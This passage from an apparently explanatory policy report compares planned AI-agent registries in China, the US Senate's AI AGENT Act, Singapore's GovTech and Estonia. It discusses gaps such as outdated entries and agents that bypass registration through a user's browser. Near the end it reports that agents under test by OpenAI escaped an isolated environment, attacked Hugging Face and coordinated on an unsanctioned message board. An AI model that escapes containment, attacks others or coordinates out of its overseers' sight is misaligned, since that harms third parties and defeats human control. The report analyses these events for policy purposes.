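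Registration on these platforms appears to be voluntary, and voluntary registries normally have poor coverage. Domain names are an exception, because most shops get one so that customers can find them, even though no law requires it. Companies that want to be found might register their agents for the same reason, such as a hotel chain whose agent takes bookings. A company whose agent only books rooms has less reason to register, and an attacker has no reason to.

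On 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, organisers launched another "registration and resolution platform" for agents' identities. 崔爽 (2026), in *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”*, doesn't name the operator, so the platform may be connected with one of the earlier projects. The organisers also published a self-discipline pact with eight commitments and called for open international standards.

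They have reason to want common standards. If the travel company registered with CAICT and a hotel's software checked only CNNIC's platform, the hotel would find no entry and might refuse a legitimate agent. A company could register on every platform, but it would then have to keep several entries up to date.

Unlike China's algorithm rules, the announcements describe no deadline for correcting an entry and no procedure for withdrawing an agent's identity code. The engineer Wu Hequan told the Wuzhen forum that agents are harder to supervise than apps because they keep learning and changing and may call other agents. An identity code is poorly suited to that problem because it stays the same when the agent changes.

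### A bill that ties registration to access

According to the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) record, Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, with no other sponsor listed, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine described it as pending there. On 1 October, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked one of Warner's AI safety bills. S. 5051 will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

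Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* calls the June text the first federal draft law to deal with the power of agents. The draft is mainly meant to promote competition. It would give users a right to appoint an agent and require large platforms to give that agent access on the same terms as the user. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

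If the company behind Marta's app wants its agent to use a booking website with 60 million American customers, it must register with the FTC before the agent connects. The FTC may let the company register by attesting that it meets the agency's terms. The FTC or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act doesn't tell a company to wait for its evaluation, so the company could apparently connect its agent on the first day and operate for almost six months before anyone examined its claims. A Chinese chatbot, by contrast, goes through review before launch. Allowing connection before review is quicker for small companies, but it would give a dishonest one half a year to collect credit card details. The delay matters for the bill's own purpose, because the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*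 (2026) presents registration as protection against malicious apps such as the one that gathered Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica.

The draft registers providers, as New York's register of large developers does. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) instead describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". The difference matters because a company could register once and then launch ten agents, and it isn't clear that the FTC would evaluate each of them under the draft. The draft lists no registration fields, so when the FTC writes the rules, it could ask for an entry for each agent or only a name and address.

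The definition of a provider includes people who run an agent only for themselves. If Marta downloaded an open-source agent and ran it on her own laptop, she would have to register before the agent could use the website's interface. If 100,000 people did this at once, the FTC and its certifiers would have to evaluate about 560 registrations a day. The agency would probably create a simpler form for these people, or most of them would ignore the rule.

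The strongest part of the design is that a platform may turn away an agent whose provider has not registered. Job sites in New York City had no reason to turn away employers that had not published a bias audit, but large platforms often sell their own agents and would want to exclude a rival's.

Platforms may exclude too many providers. To limit this, the draft would require a platform to justify each refusal on security grounds in a report to the FTC, give the provider 14 days to fix the problem, and accept an appeal. The FTC would publish these reports without personal data or business secrets. The draft doesn't specify whether the register itself will be public, so outsiders might learn more from the refusal reports than from the register.

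An agent could also avoid registration by using the website as a person would. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser. If the travel company's agent opened the booking site in Marta's browser and clicked through the pages, it might never use the special interface, and the site might not notice. Smaller businesses also fall outside the rule, so it wouldn't help the hotel in Lisbon, which takes bookings on its own website.

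Certifiers could improve accuracy because they would have to publish standards and reassess agents periodically. A certificate would count as evidence that a provider complies, though the FTC could rebut it. The independence rule only bars the FTC from approving a certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, so one that earned a quarter of its income from each of four large providers would still qualify.

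The draft goes further than the older regimes on agents that call other agents. An agent may pass on a user's authority only with the user's specific permission, and whoever receives it takes on the same duties. If Deskhand were a consumer agent, it could not hand a task to Vetta, the agent it found in a directory, without asking the user first. Agents would also have to keep real-time records of what they did and show them to the user on request. The user can order the agent to delete those records, which protects privacy but could leave an investigator with incomplete records.

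The draft would let the FTC remove a provider from the registry if the provider or its agent broke its duties, but it has no procedure for removing a single agent. If Halyard offered a shopping agent and a banking agent, and the shopping agent sold customers' data, the FTC would have to remove Halyard entirely or leave both agents registered. Officials might hesitate to cut off millions of banking customers. The FTC could adjust fines more easily, because it would count each affected user as a separate violation.

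Deregistration would also do little for someone who had already lost money. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill doesn't settle whether the user, the seller, the platform or the agent's provider should pay in that case, or in the case of Marta's four duplicate bookings.

Warner's wider package would also bring back the idea of a model registry. The Secure AI Development Act would create a public registry of frontier models on the market and require developers to submit models for testing led by the National Security Agency before release. Warner's office doesn't mention a link between the two registries. Without a link, the FTC would know who provides an agent and another office would have information about its model, but nobody could look up which agents used a faulty model.

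### Singapore's inventory for public officers

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) is building its registry as part of a set of tools called "AI assistant desk". Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore to create registry for AI agents*, which draws on The Straits Times, reports that selected officers were testing the tools and that GovTech planned a wider rollout later in 2026. The often-quoted figure of 150,000 is the number of public officers. Nobody has published the number of agents, which could be higher if officers set up separate agents for coding, reports and meetings.

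The closest older regime is the American inventory of federal AI uses, in which auditors keep finding gaps. GovTech has an advantage because it both supplies the tools and keeps the registry. Its software could create an entry whenever an officer starts an agent and record what the agent does.

It is unclear whether GovTech will do this. If officers have to fill in a form instead, the registry will probably develop the same gaps as the American one. It will also miss an agent that an officer runs on a personal account, although GovTech intends its controls to work with other companies' AI tools.

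GovTech is also developing limits on agent actions such as deleting files or emailing people outside the government. A registry is more useful when combined with these limits. If a customer gave an agent wider powers, its entry in the EU database would stay the same, possibly without anyone noticing the change. If GovTech's software both blocks external email and records that the block is on, the entry is much less likely to differ from the agent's actual permissions.

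Singapore's registry appears to be for officials only. If an agent drafted the refusal of a family's application for public housing, the family could not look up that agent. Britain's transparency records are meant to give people this kind of information. Singapore could publish shortened entries for agents that affect decisions about the public, but it would have little reason to do so for agents that only schedule meetings.

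GovTech's method would be hard to copy outside government. An employer can require its staff to use certain software and can switch off an agent that breaks the rules. A regulator that wanted the same control over private companies would have to run their agents through its own systems or trust the companies to report honestly.

### Estonia's permissions

Estonia has announced the least. Gizmodo's report mentions only a code for each agent and permissions that the agent's user could set. The plan takes little from AI registers and more from the digital identity that Estonians already use to sign documents.

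Of the four designs, Estonia's deals most directly with the information missing from the EU and Chinese forms. Those forms describe a product, so they leave out limits like Marta's €600, which applies to one person and one task. If an Estonian code included the limit, a hotel could check it before accepting a payment.

Someone has to enforce the limit, however. If the agent reports the limit itself, a faulty or malicious agent could report a different figure. A bank that refused any payment above the limit would be much more reliable, and it could do so without a national registry. Estonia would still need the code for actions that don't go through a bank, such as changing a tax return. A hotel in Lisbon would need a way to read an Estonian code, and the Estonian government hasn't announced one.

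### Old weaknesses in the new designs

Each design does best on a different weakness of the older registers:

| Weakness of older registers | Strongest answer so far | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entries | Singapore, within one employer; the US bill, for access to large platforms | Officers use private accounts; agents use an ordinary browser |
| Untrue entries | China's planned testing in sensitive sectors | Officials choose too few sectors |
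| Outdated entries | Singapore, if software creates the entries | Officers have to update forms by hand |
| No help for someone who meets an unknown agent | China's lookup platforms | Companies use rival platforms |
| No record of permissions | Estonia | Nobody enforces the limits |

Outdated entries are the most neglected weakness, given how often agents change. Neither the Chinese announcements nor Warner's draft would clearly require a new entry when a company replaced an agent's model or gave it a payment tool. Warner's draft would require providers to keep each agent within its duties at all times, so the FTC could punish a harmful change afterwards. But a platform that checked the register would see only that the provider was still listed.

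The designs also leave out agents that don't work for anyone outside their developer. Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he cited the attack when he introduced the bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a follow-up investigation found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate. The FTC's registry would not have covered these agents, because OpenAI was testing them and no customer had appointed them. The testing in Warner's companion bill might have covered the underlying models before release, but that bill's public registry would have listed them only once OpenAI put them on the market.

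Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and permissions. That may help explain why the Chinese platforms concentrate on identity and cooperation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, so such caps can fail too. An identity code would have helped investigators only if the agents had kept presenting it after they escaped.
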